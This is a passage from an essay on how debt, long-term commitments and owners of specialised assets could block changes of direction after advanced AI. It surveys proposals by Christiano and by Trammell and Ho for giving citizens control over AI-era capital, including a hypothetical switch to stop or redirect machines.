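Debt can leave an owner too little time to act on that notice, as seems to have happened to the indebted aerospace company. For an AI, long-term contracts and promises to other AI systems could have the same effect as loans. Christiano suggests that people could pool their resources now and negotiate later over what to do with them, which keeps the promises vague enough that people can still honor them after changing their minds. But borrowing also helps an owner grow faster, and people who refuse all debt might fall behind a rival that borrows, so it makes more sense to limit debt than to ban it.

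The owners and managers of specialised assets may try to prevent a change of goal, as coal companies have done. Christiano lists self-interested institutions among his eleven failures but thinks they are weaker than people, since companies mostly do what influential people want. The fossil-fuel case suggests that this should not reassure us much when those people own the assets that would lose value. Even if people start with an open mind about the future, the owners of the largest factories might already have spent years arguing for more of what those factories make.

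How easily people could overrule those owners depends on who controls the capital. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank proposals for sharing the wealth from AI by how much control they give citizens. A basic income gives people cash, but they can influence the factories only through voting and regulation. A state wealth fund can also act as a shareholder. If citizens own shares themselves, they can vote on company decisions directly. Citizens would have the most control if they owned particular machines fitted with a switch that let them redirect, stop or destroy them.

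Trammell and Ho offer the switch mainly as an illustration and warn that it could be very dangerous. It separates the power to stop a machine from the power to redirect it, which shareholders' votes combine. A switch that only stops a machine would let citizens block a use they disliked, somewhat as workers can by striking. They could give the machine a new purpose only if they could also redirect it and someone had built it to be capable of other uses.
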